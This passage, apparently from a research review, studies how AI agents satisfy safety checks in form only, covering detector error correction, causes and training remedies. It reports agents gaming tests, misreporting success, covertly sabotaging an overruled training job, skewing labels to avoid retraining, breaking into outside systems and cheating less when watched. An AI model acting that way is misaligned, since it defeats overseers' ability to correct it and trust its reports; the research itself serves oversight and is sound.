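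Thaman gives a much smaller upper limit, 1.3%, because the paper counts each separately scored step or chain as an observation. That limit implies about 280 observations, and 40 instances of six steps plus 35 chains would make 275. If an agent that forges one step of a task tends to forge others too, 275 scores contain less information than 275 unrelated runs would, and the appropriate limit is somewhere between 1.3% and 8.8%. Repeated runs of the same scenario cause the same problem, which testers can reduce by using more scenarios with fewer repeats. Even for Claude Opus 5.5, which is near the top of Gray Swan's list, the interval around 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

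### Correcting for an imperfect detector

With thousands of runs, a program or a model judge usually has to do the counting, and it makes mistakes of its own. Let *p* be the true rate, *s* the share of real cases that the detector catches and *w* the share of sound runs that it wrongly flags. The share of all runs that it flags is then

*f* = *s* × *p* + *w* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for the true rate gives

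*p* = (*f* − *w*) ÷ (*s* − *w*)

If the detector flags 6% of runs, catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of sound runs, the true rate is (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1%. In 10,000 runs, that means 513 real cases, of which the detector catches 410 and misses 103. It also flags 190 of the 9,487 sound runs, so almost a third of the 600 flagged runs are sound. The corrected rate is close to the raw one only because the missed cases offset more than half of the false flags.

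The correction is sensitive to its inputs, especially when the behaviour is rare. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of sound runs instead of 2%, the same 6% flag rate would imply a true rate of 1.3%. If it wrongly flagged 6%, false alarms alone could explain every flag.

Detection rates also vary between tasks. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check ImpossibleBench runs for cheating. It caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the short problems but only 42% to 50% on the larger software tasks, where Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Some of the cheats Sonnet 4 missed came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the code compatible with older versions. This variation can distort an operator's estimate of how often cheating happens. For example, an operator might measure a detection rate of 87% on short problems, then use the detector on large tasks, where it catches only 46% of cheats. If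 it flags 6% of all runs there and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, the operator would estimate a cheating rate of 4.7%, when the true rate is 9.1%.

Getting these inputs requires comparing the detector with labels that people have checked. METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of manually reviewed runs, because it had been using model judges to monitor its evaluations and had no reliable labels to test the judges against. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 600 runs by hand and changed 32 of the original labels, or 5.3%. If the behaviour itself occurs in about 5% of runs, errors of that size can double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

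### What biases the figures

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, the claim means that the model scored better on evaluations somebody built. Testers usually build a temptation into these evaluations, because otherwise they would have to pay for many runs to see a few cases. This is reasonable for comparing models, but the resulting rates are too high to predict how often the behavior happens in ordinary work.

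*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* argues that impossible tasks show only whether models exploit faulty specifications, but reports that models also exploit realistic tasks if these are hard enough. The behaviour therefore need not be an artefact of tests with impossible tasks. The effect of difficulty depends on the test. In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, the opposite of Thaman's result. This is probably because Thaman's harder tasks make honest work longer without changing the shortcut, whereas cheating is also difficult in ImpossibleBench's large software projects, where an agent may barely understand the code.

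*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, gives the best figure for ordinary use. It examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent that could not convert a failing test deleted it and reported the conversion as complete. In others, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Such a claim would be vacuous compliance if a self-attested check accepted it. But the 2% also covers other kinds of overselling, and it is a share of all sessions, including many in which no check applied.

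Measured rates can also be too low, because models may behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran two Claude models in an environment that offers an obvious chance to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on one environment, but they suggest that a model that notices a test without being told could cheat far less in the test than elsewhere. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap.

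The same post shows how much a model's ranking can depend on the scenarios. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, but the two tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's.

A tester can limit this bias by rebuilding scenarios from real sessions, with the same instructions, file names and clutter, and by running a second version in which the agent is told it is being tested. If the rate falls sharply when the agent is told, the lower rate is a poor estimate of how often the agent does this when unobserved. If the rate does not fall, the agent may be indifferent to tests, or it may have recognised the first version as a test too.

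Cases that no detector flags are the hardest to count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model judge to look for cheating in its tests of hacking skills. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and treats its rates as lower bounds because the judge misses some attempts. AISI estimated how many the judge misses by using cheating that people had already identified. If people overlook the same subtle cases as the judge, this estimate is too low. Asking the agents is not a reliable way to find the missed cases, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning would also miss cases. Among the models in Thaman's benchmark that show their reasoning, 28% of exploits came without any stated rationale.

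People therefore have to read some runs that nothing has flagged. They can skip every run that the check rejected, because vacuous compliance occurs only where the check passed. They also need a written rule for what counts as empty compliance. When Luo and colleagues counted how often agents verified their own work, their rule excluded statements such as "looks correct" but included a command that merely lists a finished file. That rule suits a study of whether agents check anything, but a reviewer looking for empty compliance also needs to ask whether the result would have been different if the work had been bad.

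Reviewers also need to read many unflagged runs to show that few exploits were missed. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs and found 47 real exploits, then reviewed 50 unflagged runs and found none. Up to 7.1% of the unflagged runs could still be exploits. Since 4.6% of runs were flagged on average, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. To lower the limit for unflagged runs to 1%, reviewers would have to read about 380 of them and find no exploits.

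## How to find out why an agent complied emptily

An operator who knows that 15% of an agent's passes are vacuous needs to know the cause before deciding what to change. A clearer instruction may help an agent that misunderstood a requirement, but not one that lacks the tools to meet it. The cause is rarely clear from the run alone, because different causes can leave the same empty file.

Suppose an agent has to back up each folder before deleting it, and in 40 of 100 runs it saves an empty archive. This could have at least six explanations. For each one, the table gives one thing to change before running the same tasks again.

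| Explanation | Change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not know the purpose | Add "We must be able to restore every deleted file" | Most archives now contain the files |
| It could not make a proper backup | Ask for the backup alone, with no deletion to follow | The archives are still empty |
| It copied an example | Replace the old backup script in the folder | The archives change with the script |
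| It followed other agents | Change the record of what other agents did | The rate rises and falls with the record |
| Training rewarded it for getting past checks | Test the same model from before that training | The earlier version can make backups and leaves fewer empty |
| It meant to defeat the requirement | Remove its reason for objecting to backups | The empty archives disappear |

Several explanations can be true at once. If stating the purpose cuts the empty archives from 40 to 10, the remaining 10 probably have another cause. An added sentence can also reduce empty archives for reasons unrelated to what it explains, for example by suggesting that someone is watching. To check for this, the tester should also try a sentence such as "Please take care with the backups", which adds emphasis without explaining anything.

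### Not knowing and not being able

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. The instructions told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also required every test to pass for the work to be accepted. As in ImpossibleBench, no honest solution could pass. Two Claude models never cheated. In the runs used as the baseline here, the other five cheated 88% of the time.

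The researchers then added a short instruction to follow the specification when a test contradicts it, leave the test failing, and report the conflict. None of the five models cheated in the next 200 runs. The agents were able to report the conflict, so inability does not explain the earlier cheating.

It is less clear that ignorance explains the empty compliance. The new instruction stated the priority, but it also told the agents exactly what to do and assured them that reporting a conflict was acceptable. Any of these could have made the difference. A tester could separate their effects by adding only the priority in one set of runs and only the assurance in another.

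An order can also make an agent notice a conflict. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a simulated hospital with a target for patient satisfaction. When Qwen3.6-27B was ordered to meet the target, it honestly reported that the scores were too low. When it was only given an incentive to meet the target, it invented higher scores and never mentioned a rule against fabrication in its reasoning. One proposed explanation is that a direct order draws attention to the conflict. Pointing out the conflict without ordering the agent to do anything would test this.

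An agent that is unable to break a rule can look obedient. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, Potham (2025) had six models move around a small grid towards a green square while obeying a rule, such as never picking up a blue key. Llama 4 Scout kept that rule in 95% of runs, while the more capable Llama 4 Maverick kept it in 30%. Scout seemed safer only because it usually failed to pick anything up.

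Potham also ran every scenario without the rule. Testers need this comparison because if an agent leaves the key alone even when it is free to take it, leaving it alone under the rule isn't evidence of obedience. All six models always kept another rule, to pick up a yellow ball before opening any door. Potham suggests that the positive wording helped, but some models may have kept the rule only because they never managed to open a door.

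An agent that can do a task may also be unable to do it while following a rule. In one scenario, the rule was only that agents had to walk around some red tiles, but it cut their average success from 80% to 14%. The test used small models from 2025 and ran ten trials per condition, so the exact rates matter less than the method. Similarly, an agent that can make backups and delete folders may still fail when it has to do both in order.

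### Wording, fines and pressure

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant choosing a printer toner supplier. A regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest supplier without one. Agents that broke the rule mostly did so openly, but the study's method of changing one feature of the situation at a time would also work for investigating empty compliance.

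Compliance depended heavily on how the rule was worded. Eleven of the twelve models complied in at least 96% of runs when told that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, with no mention of a fine. When the models were told only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. Some of that drop may be due to uncertainty about what the softer wording required.

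Adding a fine sometimes made compliance worse. Under the strict wording, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the instructions mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine. Breaking the rule was certain to save $2,400, so the risk was worth taking on cost alone. Compliance returned to 100% when the instructions described a $7,200 fine as likely, since a fine that size would be worth risking only if the chance of paying it were below one in three. Five other models stayed at 100% despite the $2,400 fine.

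Deadlines had the broadest effect. With the softer wording and the small fine, every model complied at most 9% of the time when the request was urgent. Without the deadline, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash had complied at least 84% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast had already been at 8%, so the deadline explains little of its low compliance. An order to obey the law regardless of what the user asked raised Qwen's compliance to 100%, but DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at zero.

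Different kinds of pressure can have different effects. Ozer and Nti found that, among the three models in their original sample that cheated, a history of criticised failures raised cheating from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged, at 67%. This breakdown is exploratory, and the planned test of pressure overall was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A tester who wants to know whether pressure causes empty compliance should therefore remove the pressure the agent actually faces rather than add a dramatic threat.

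### Copying examples and following other agents

Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of stock disclaimers and perfunctory tests, so an agent might produce empty ones out of habit. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. In the nearest evidence, *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026), small models were trained on answers from another model that sometimes rationalised breaking a rule. The small models learned to do the same, in some cases from examples in which no answer would have broken a rule. This makes copying plausible, but it does not show that human boilerplate has the same effect.

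The evidence about the influence of other agents is much better. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) put coding agents in teams and gave them problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Each agent could open a file showing its teammates' previous work and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

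Those figures come from live teams, so the agents that saw a cheat may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model in the study, cheated in 44% of runs when the record showed no accepted cheats and in 96% when it showed one. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

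A teammate's cheat could have this effect because it shows how to cheat or because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed. To separate the two, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only the record about it. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, they copied it 68% of the time. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. Approval therefore makes agents more likely to copy a cheat, but some copy a working method without it.

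Agents working alone also cheated more after reading that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty team record without it. Vaid interprets the sentence as a form of permission. But the sentence also describes what the check requires and doesn't mention anything another agent did, so the result is equally consistent with agents trying to get past checks.

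### The incentive argument

In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that such behaviour is a natural result of how developers train agents. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Training rewards an agent for completing its task.
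2. It penalises the agent when a monitor detects that it broke a safety rule.
3. The monitor misses some violations.
4. In some tasks, breaking the rule therefore earns more on average than keeping it, even after the penalties.
5. Training makes an agent do more of whatever earns more.
6. In those tasks, training favours an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles over one that treats them as evidence of what people want.

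Empty compliance fits this argument well, because the check itself passes and a monitor has less to detect. Suppose that an agent finishes a task 70% of the time if it complies honestly and 95% of the time if it complies emptily. Finishing earns 1 and being caught costs 1. If the monitor catches a share *q* of empty compliance, the average rewards are

honest: 0.70

empty: 0.95 − *q*

Empty compliance pays more unless the monitor catches it more than 25% of the time. The threshold moves if the example changes:

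| Change to the example | Detection rate above which honesty pays more |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Honest compliance finishes 90% of tasks | 5% |
| Being caught costs 5 | 5% |
| An agent that is caught also loses its payment | 13% |
| The monitor wrongly penalises 5% of honest runs | 30% |

Making honest compliance easier lowers the threshold, so it should reduce empty compliance under both this explanation and inability, and can't distinguish between them. The first table therefore suggests asking for the backup alone. An agent that can't make a backup will still fail, but one that was cutting corners to finish the deletion will no longer have a reason to.

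The calculation also assumes that the detection rate stays fixed. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that under stronger auditing, the remaining violations are better hidden. Suppose that the monitor catches 40% of ordinary empty compliance but only 10% of a more careful version that finishes 90% of tasks. The ordinary version earns 0.55, honesty earns 0.70 and the careful version earns 0.80. The monitor deters the version its designers tested, but an agent still earns more from the careful version than from honesty. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if penalties are large enough, but only if evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance which runs will be audited.

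The first three premises describe ordinary practice, and the fourth depends on the task. The fifth has experimental support. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks led all four models tested to exploit their graders. Instructions not to do so delayed and reduced the exploitation but did not prevent it. However, the models already knew about the exploits from their instructions or from training documents. This matters because training can reinforce only what an agent tries. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, report that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

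The obvious test is to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, as Thaman's comparison of the DeepSeek siblings roughly does. The results don't always match what the argument would suggest. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested whether such training had made Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from both stages, more inclined to please its grader, and did not find the effect. This is a reason for caution about the argument but doesn't refute it, because the study was a course project on one model and the argument concerns only tasks where cheating earns reward.

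Most operators have no access to earlier versions of a model, but they can change what the check requires. If a check that required a file named "backup" now requires one larger than a megabyte, an agent that is trying to pass the check may start padding its archives, while an agent that copied an old script will probably continue as before.

Telling agents that they are being watched is a less reliable test. Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3's cheating fell from 95% to 43% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97% to 75%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated about as often as before. However, those two considered detection in more than half of the runs where they cheated, up from less than a fifth. In one run, Qwen edited a test and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why. So a steady cheating rate doesn't show that an agent is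 indifferent to the check.

Agents can respond to a check that does not exist. Gans and Holden recount that many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident already had the answers they needed. These agents continued their attacks to defeat a check they expected on how they had obtained the answers, but OpenAI's grader had no such check.

### A deliberate case

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case of deliberate empty compliance, found while testing models in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI company's research agent had to run a training job that would remove part of a model's capacity for introspection. The agent had objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent, but the project lead had overruled it. In the main example, Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the job so that the intervention ran but did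 nothing, then reported a successful run without mentioning the change. It admitted the change only when the lead asked specific questions.

The required step was an experiment rather than a safety check, and Gemini thought the experiment's purpose was harmful. Otherwise the case has the features of vacuous compliance: the step took place, the records looked normal and the intended effect was missing. The other explanations fit badly. Gemini knew what the job was for because it had read the discussion, and it could have left the job alone or refused openly. It also hid what it had done, which it would have had no reason to do after an honest mistake.

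Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. In the other eight it told the team. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 did anything covert, in one run of 20. Lynch and colleagues give several reasons not to treat these figures as a ranking:

- They went looking for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different version might have caught out other models.
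- Twenty runs give only a rough rate. Eleven covert cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 34% to 74%.
- Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Covert sabotage was about as common with such a remark (7 of 12) as without one (4 of 8), but these numbers are too small to show whether suspecting a test mattered.

A second experiment in the same work offers a better way to test for a motive. Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 records in which an AI had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label the AI as compliant or non-compliant with its operator. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use records with this label to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When told that the label "compliant" would carry that kind of penalty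 instead, it gave the wrong label 3% of the time. The records and the question were the same, so misunderstanding the question cannot explain the difference.

The method can also reveal a mixture of causes. Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86% to 17% when the consequence was reversed, but was still 28% when the prompt mentioned no consequence. Some of those errors came from a loose definition, which let a model count an ethical refusal as compliance with a higher rule. With a stricter definition and the original consequence, its error rate was 7%, though in 76% of cases it gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose. The records concerned issues that Claude models tend to care about, so lower error rates among other companies' models don't show that those models would be reliable on issues they care about.

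An operator can do the same with a requirement that an agent seems to dislike, by keeping the steps the same and changing the stated consequence. If the agent performs the steps properly only when it doesn't object to the consequence, it probably understood them all along.

### How far stated reasoning can settle the question

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is most useful for ruling out ignorance as the cause. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* reports that the stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 violations. Ozer and Nti found that in 97% of the runs where agents cheated on contradictory tests, the agents had recognised the conflict. But an agent that knows a rule may not know its purpose, and an agent whose reasoning never mentions the rule may still have known it.

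*AM-Bench* (2026) assesses this reasoning by whether the agent showed awareness of the threat in the scenario, noticed an opportunity to misbehave, recognised that taking it would be wrong, and justified its choice. An agent that did none of the first three may not have understood the situation. If it did all four, it understood the situation, but the justification it gave may not be what caused the action.

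Even a clear contradiction between an agent's reasoning and its action does not prove intent. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes poker-playing agents that correctly restated a rule for when to raise, worked out numbers that met its condition for raising, and then played more cautiously. In almost all of the 218 cases where agents misapplied a rule, they erred toward caution. They had nothing obvious to gain by evading the rule, so a similar contradiction in a safety task could also be an error of inference.

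The agent's stated reason may itself be a product of training. If a chain of reasoning ends in an action that earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning along with the action. Baum argues that, even when nobody scores the reasoning, this favours motivated reasoning, which works towards a convenient conclusion. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning progressed, models used more motivated reasoning to justify breaking the principles they were supposed to follow. In an example from *Trilemma* (2026), an agent acknowledges that a statement is false and then convinces itself that "it's not a lie".

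An agent's report to the user is even weaker evidence. Only 30% of the cheating runs in Ozer and Nti's study ended with a report that clearly explained the conflict. Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised the conflict in all 120 of its runs but never clearly explained it. Asking a model what it would do is no better. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding runs.

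An agent's stated reasoning is still a good source of explanations to test. If an agent writes that it left an archive empty because the disk was full, the operator can free space and run the task again. Vaid's agents often wrote that they had copied a cheat because the system had accepted it. Reversing the acceptance reduced the copying, so the reason they gave was real, but most of them would have copied the cheat anyway.

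## How to train agents to serve the purpose of a check

An agent may understand a requirement and be able to meet it, yet satisfy only its form because it learned to in training. Developers, and companies that fine-tune open models, can then change what they reward, the examples the model learns from, the reasons they give it, or the reward for reporting that it fell short. Nobody appears to have published a training experiment on empty compliance with safety checks. Researchers have come closest by training models to write software tests that can catch a fault. Most of the other evidence concerns cheating or misconduct in general, so applying it to safety checks requires inference.

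### Rewarding tests for the faults they catch

If training rewards an agent for including a test, an empty test earns as much reward as a good one. Rewarding coverage is only slightly better. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that some sets of tests reached 100% coverage but caught only 4% of planted faults.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a version of Qwen for writing tests that distinguished correct code from incorrect code. The model received faulty code from a Python project and a description of the fault, then wrote a test. The training software ran that test on the faulty code, the developers' own repair and up to eight attempted repairs, which had already been labelled right or wrong using the project's official tests. The model never received any of the repairs.

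| What the model submits | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid test | −0.2 |
| A test that passes on the faulty code or fails on the developers' repair | 0 |
| A test that separates those two, but scores below 0.8 on the attempted repairs | 0.2 |
| The same, with a score of at least 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a perfect score | 1.0 |

The score on the attempted repairs is

½ × (share of right repairs accepted + share of wrong repairs rejected)

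Suppose there are four right repairs and four wrong ones. A test that accepts all the right repairs and two of the wrong ones scores ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75 and earns 0.2. A test that accepts all the right repairs and only one wrong one scores 0.875 and earns 0.5. A test that always passes earns nothing because it passes on the faulty code, and so does one that always fails, because it fails on the developers' repair.

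Before training, 22.2% of the model's tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' repair, compared with 62.2% afterwards. Tao and colleagues also measured whether the tests helped a separate agent repair the code. That agent fixed 61.2% of the faults without tests, 57.3% with tests from the untrained model, and 64.1% with tests from the trained model. Requiring tests can therefore make the work worse if the tests are bad.

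Reinforcement learning with this reward worked only after the model had imitated 5,000 examples from a stronger one. When it started from the untrained model, the reward stayed low, probably because so few attempts earned anything that training had little to reinforce. The model's skill also varied between programming languages absent from this training. It wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust tasks but only 2.4% of Java tasks.

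Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, used planted faults instead of attempted repairs. The basic score for a set of tests was

0.2 × (share of tests that pass on correct code) + 0.8 × (share of planted faults caught)

They gave coverage no weight because rewarding it encourages assertions such as `f(x) is not None`, which run the code without checking that the result is correct. But the formula still rewards a test like this with a score of 0.2, even if it catches no faults, because it passes on correct code. By the same formula, the untrained model's tests averaged about 0.17 on the main benchmark. The training method reinforces attempts that beat the average of eight attempts at the same task, so it could reinforce a test like this early in training.

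Something like this may have happened when Huang and colleagues trained a model on the basic score alone. On a benchmark drawn from real projects, the share of the model's tests that passed on correct code rose from 46.7% to 76.7%. But the share of planted faults the tests caught fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. A model that had learned to write safe but uninformative assertions would produce this pattern, though the figures do not show what the tests contained.

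The full method gives credit to each test separately. If three tests are the first to catch 40, 2 and 0 of 100 planted faults, the average is 14, so the tests receive +26, −12 and −14 points, which the software then scales down. The third test loses credit even though it belongs to a good set. The method also adds a bonus for using few tests. On the main benchmark, the model trained this way caught 49.9% of the planted faults, compared with 14.5% before training and 18.9% after training with the basic score alone. On competition problems, where the faults were real mistakes in submitted programs, the share caught rose from 11.6% to 44.6%.

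On real projects, the gain was smaller, from 16.6% to 23.1%, and 42.4% of the trained model's tests failed on correct code. A team that required every test to pass would have to discard or repair those tests.

The two rewards also differ in how they treat a test that just records what the code does. In training, Huang and colleagues always gave the model correct code, so it could earn a high score by copying the code's output into its assertions. If it did the same with the shop that charges a 1% restocking fee instead of 10%, it would write a precise test that requires the wrong fee. The reward Tao and colleagues used gives nothing for such a test, because it rewards only tests that fail on the code the model was shown.

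A reward for making faulty code fail needs a second part. *ATGen* (2025) rewards a model when faulty code crashes on its test or gives a different answer from the one the test expects. A test with a wrong expected answer could earn that reward too, since even correct code would fail it, so *ATGen* also rewards accurate expected answers. *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026), which trains models to plan tests for computer hardware, rewards detecting faults only when the plan has achieved basic functionality.

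The same design could work for confirmation messages. A trainer could prepare pairs of tasks that differ only in a detail that makes one of them dangerous, such as whether a mailing list has 4 recipients or 412. A simulated user who knows what she wants, but sees only the agent's message, would decide whether to approve. The agent would earn the full reward only if she approved the harmless action and refused the dangerous one. A message such as "Proceed?" would fail, because she would have to give the same answer to both. Nobody seems to have tried this. The main risk is that the agent learns phrases that sway the simulated user without informing a real one, so the trainer would also have to test the messages on people.

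### Rewarding what a hidden check finds

Trainers can also pay an agent mainly for passing a check that it cannot see. Tao and colleagues did this when they trained the agent that repaired code. It could see the results of one official test, but most of the reward depended on the rest:

| Result of the repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid, for example because the agent edited a test | 0 |
| Fails the test whose results the agent sees | 0.1 |
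| Passes that test but fails the full official tests | 0.2 |
| Passes everything after revision | 1.0 |
| Passes everything at the first attempt | 1.5 |

An agent that satisfies only the visible test misses most of the reward. But if the task is too hard for it, it still earns twice as much reward by satisfying that test as by failing it. Setting the reward to 0.1 in both cases would remove this incentive, but would also give the agent less credit for partial progress.

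Training raised the share of faults that the agent fixed without tests from 61.2% to 68.3%. With the trained model's tests, it fixed 72.6%. That system also used more computation than the original agent, so we can't attribute the whole gain to training.

A hidden check is only as good as its test cases. For code, a trained model may be able to write them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewards based on one trained model's tests improved another model about as much as rewards based on known correct answers. Tao and colleagues found that generated tests worked slightly less well than official ones, with their repair agent fixing 70.9% of faults after training on generated tests and 72.6% after training on official ones. If a generated test wrongly rejected a correct repair during training, the agent received a reward of only 0.1.

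Developers should probably close gaps in the environment where they can, as Thaman did by moving the grader out of the agent's reach, before they adjust the reward.

### How learned cheating spreads

Models also learn from examples, and they can learn something broader than the particular trick an example shows. This is a reason not to tolerate a few empty archives or forged completion markers among the examples, even if they do little harm. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where this did only minor harm, such as giving a weather forecast that leaves somebody caught in the rain. Successful cheating then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating meant doing serious harm, such as forging an eviction notice. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on tasks without oversight, successful cheating on tasks where it had to evade oversight rose from 23%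 to 50%.

Every prompt in that experiment explained how the reward worked and made clear that the cheat was forbidden. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the figures do not predict how far cheating would spread in ordinary work. But other experiments have found similar effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more likely to deceive people, make things up and sabotage oversight.

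*Countdown-Code* (2026) traces some cheating to the examples a model learns from before reinforcement learning. In its tasks, a model can earn a reward by solving a problem or by tampering with the program that tests the answer. Reinforcement learning made cheating more common in models that had already learned it from examples, and the cheating carried over to coding tasks outside the training set. Developers therefore need to screen the examples as well as the reward.

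If trainers filter examples only by whether they passed a check, some empty compliance will get through. Tao and colleagues kept an example if its test was valid in form and failed on the faulty code, but they did not require the test to pass on the developers' repair. The stronger model that supplied the examples wrote valid tests for 73.4% of tasks on their benchmark, so some of its examples probably contained tests that no correct repair could pass. For a safety check, a trainer could keep an example only if the protection worked, for instance if the files in the agent's backup could be restored.

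Training on good examples can reverse some of the damage done by bad ones. *Persona Features* reports that a model became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and that training it on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when the answers were on a different subject. The paper claims this only for that kind of misalignment, and it did not test the method on agents that had learned to cheat on checks.

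### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

When developers know or suspect that a flaw in a training task allows a shortcut, but cannot remove the flaw, they can use *inoculation prompting*. They state in the training instructions that the shortcut is acceptable, then leave that statement out when they deploy the model.

Trainers can keep an agent from learning to cheat by explicitly permitting the shortcut that a training task rewards. Suppose a task accepts any archive with the right name, and an agent discovers that an empty one passes. If the trainer has told the agent that the company must be able to restore the files, training rewards the agent for defeating a request while appearing to meet it. The agent may start to treat other requests the same way. If the trainer has instead told the agent that any archive with the right name will do in this exercise, the empty archive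 is what the trainer asked for. The reward then teaches the agent to take a shortcut when its instructions allow one, which they don't in ordinary use.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models which learned to cheat without permission became clearly more misaligned at about the time the cheating began. Models whose training prompts presented cheating as acceptable scored much like models that had never learned to cheat.

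In the same work, researchers tried to give a model this idea in advance by training it on documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed that belief much more often, even when researchers argued against it, and described its own cheating more favourably. But the training did not prevent the misalignment from spreading. A model's stated view of a shortcut is therefore weak evidence about what it will learn from being rewarded for taking it.

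Inoculation limits the spread of cheating but does not stop the cheating itself. The agent still practises making empty archives, and may make them again whenever its instructions seem to allow it, which an operator could suggest by accident. Vaid's agents cheated far more often after reading that the system labels code as accepted when it passes the visible tests, even though that statement does not mention cheating.

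*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method. It labels training tasks by how the work will be evaluated, so that the model can learn to adjust its behaviour to the label. A developer might label some backup tasks "checked by file name" and others "checked by restoring the files", then use the stricter label in deployment. The paper's two experiments are small, and it presents them only as initial evidence.

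### Training with reasons

An agent trained on examples of asking people for confirmation may learn only to ask. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether it helps to include the reasons for good behaviour in training. They put Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, in fictional situations where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so in an average of 22% of runs.

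The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI faced similar temptations and never gave in. For a second set, they instructed the AI to think about openness, rules and human decisions, then removed this instruction before training. The AI behaved well in both sets, but in the second it usually explained why.

| Training examples | Harmful behaviour in the tests |
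|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| Good behaviour | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasons | about 3% |
| Good behaviour with reasons, almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

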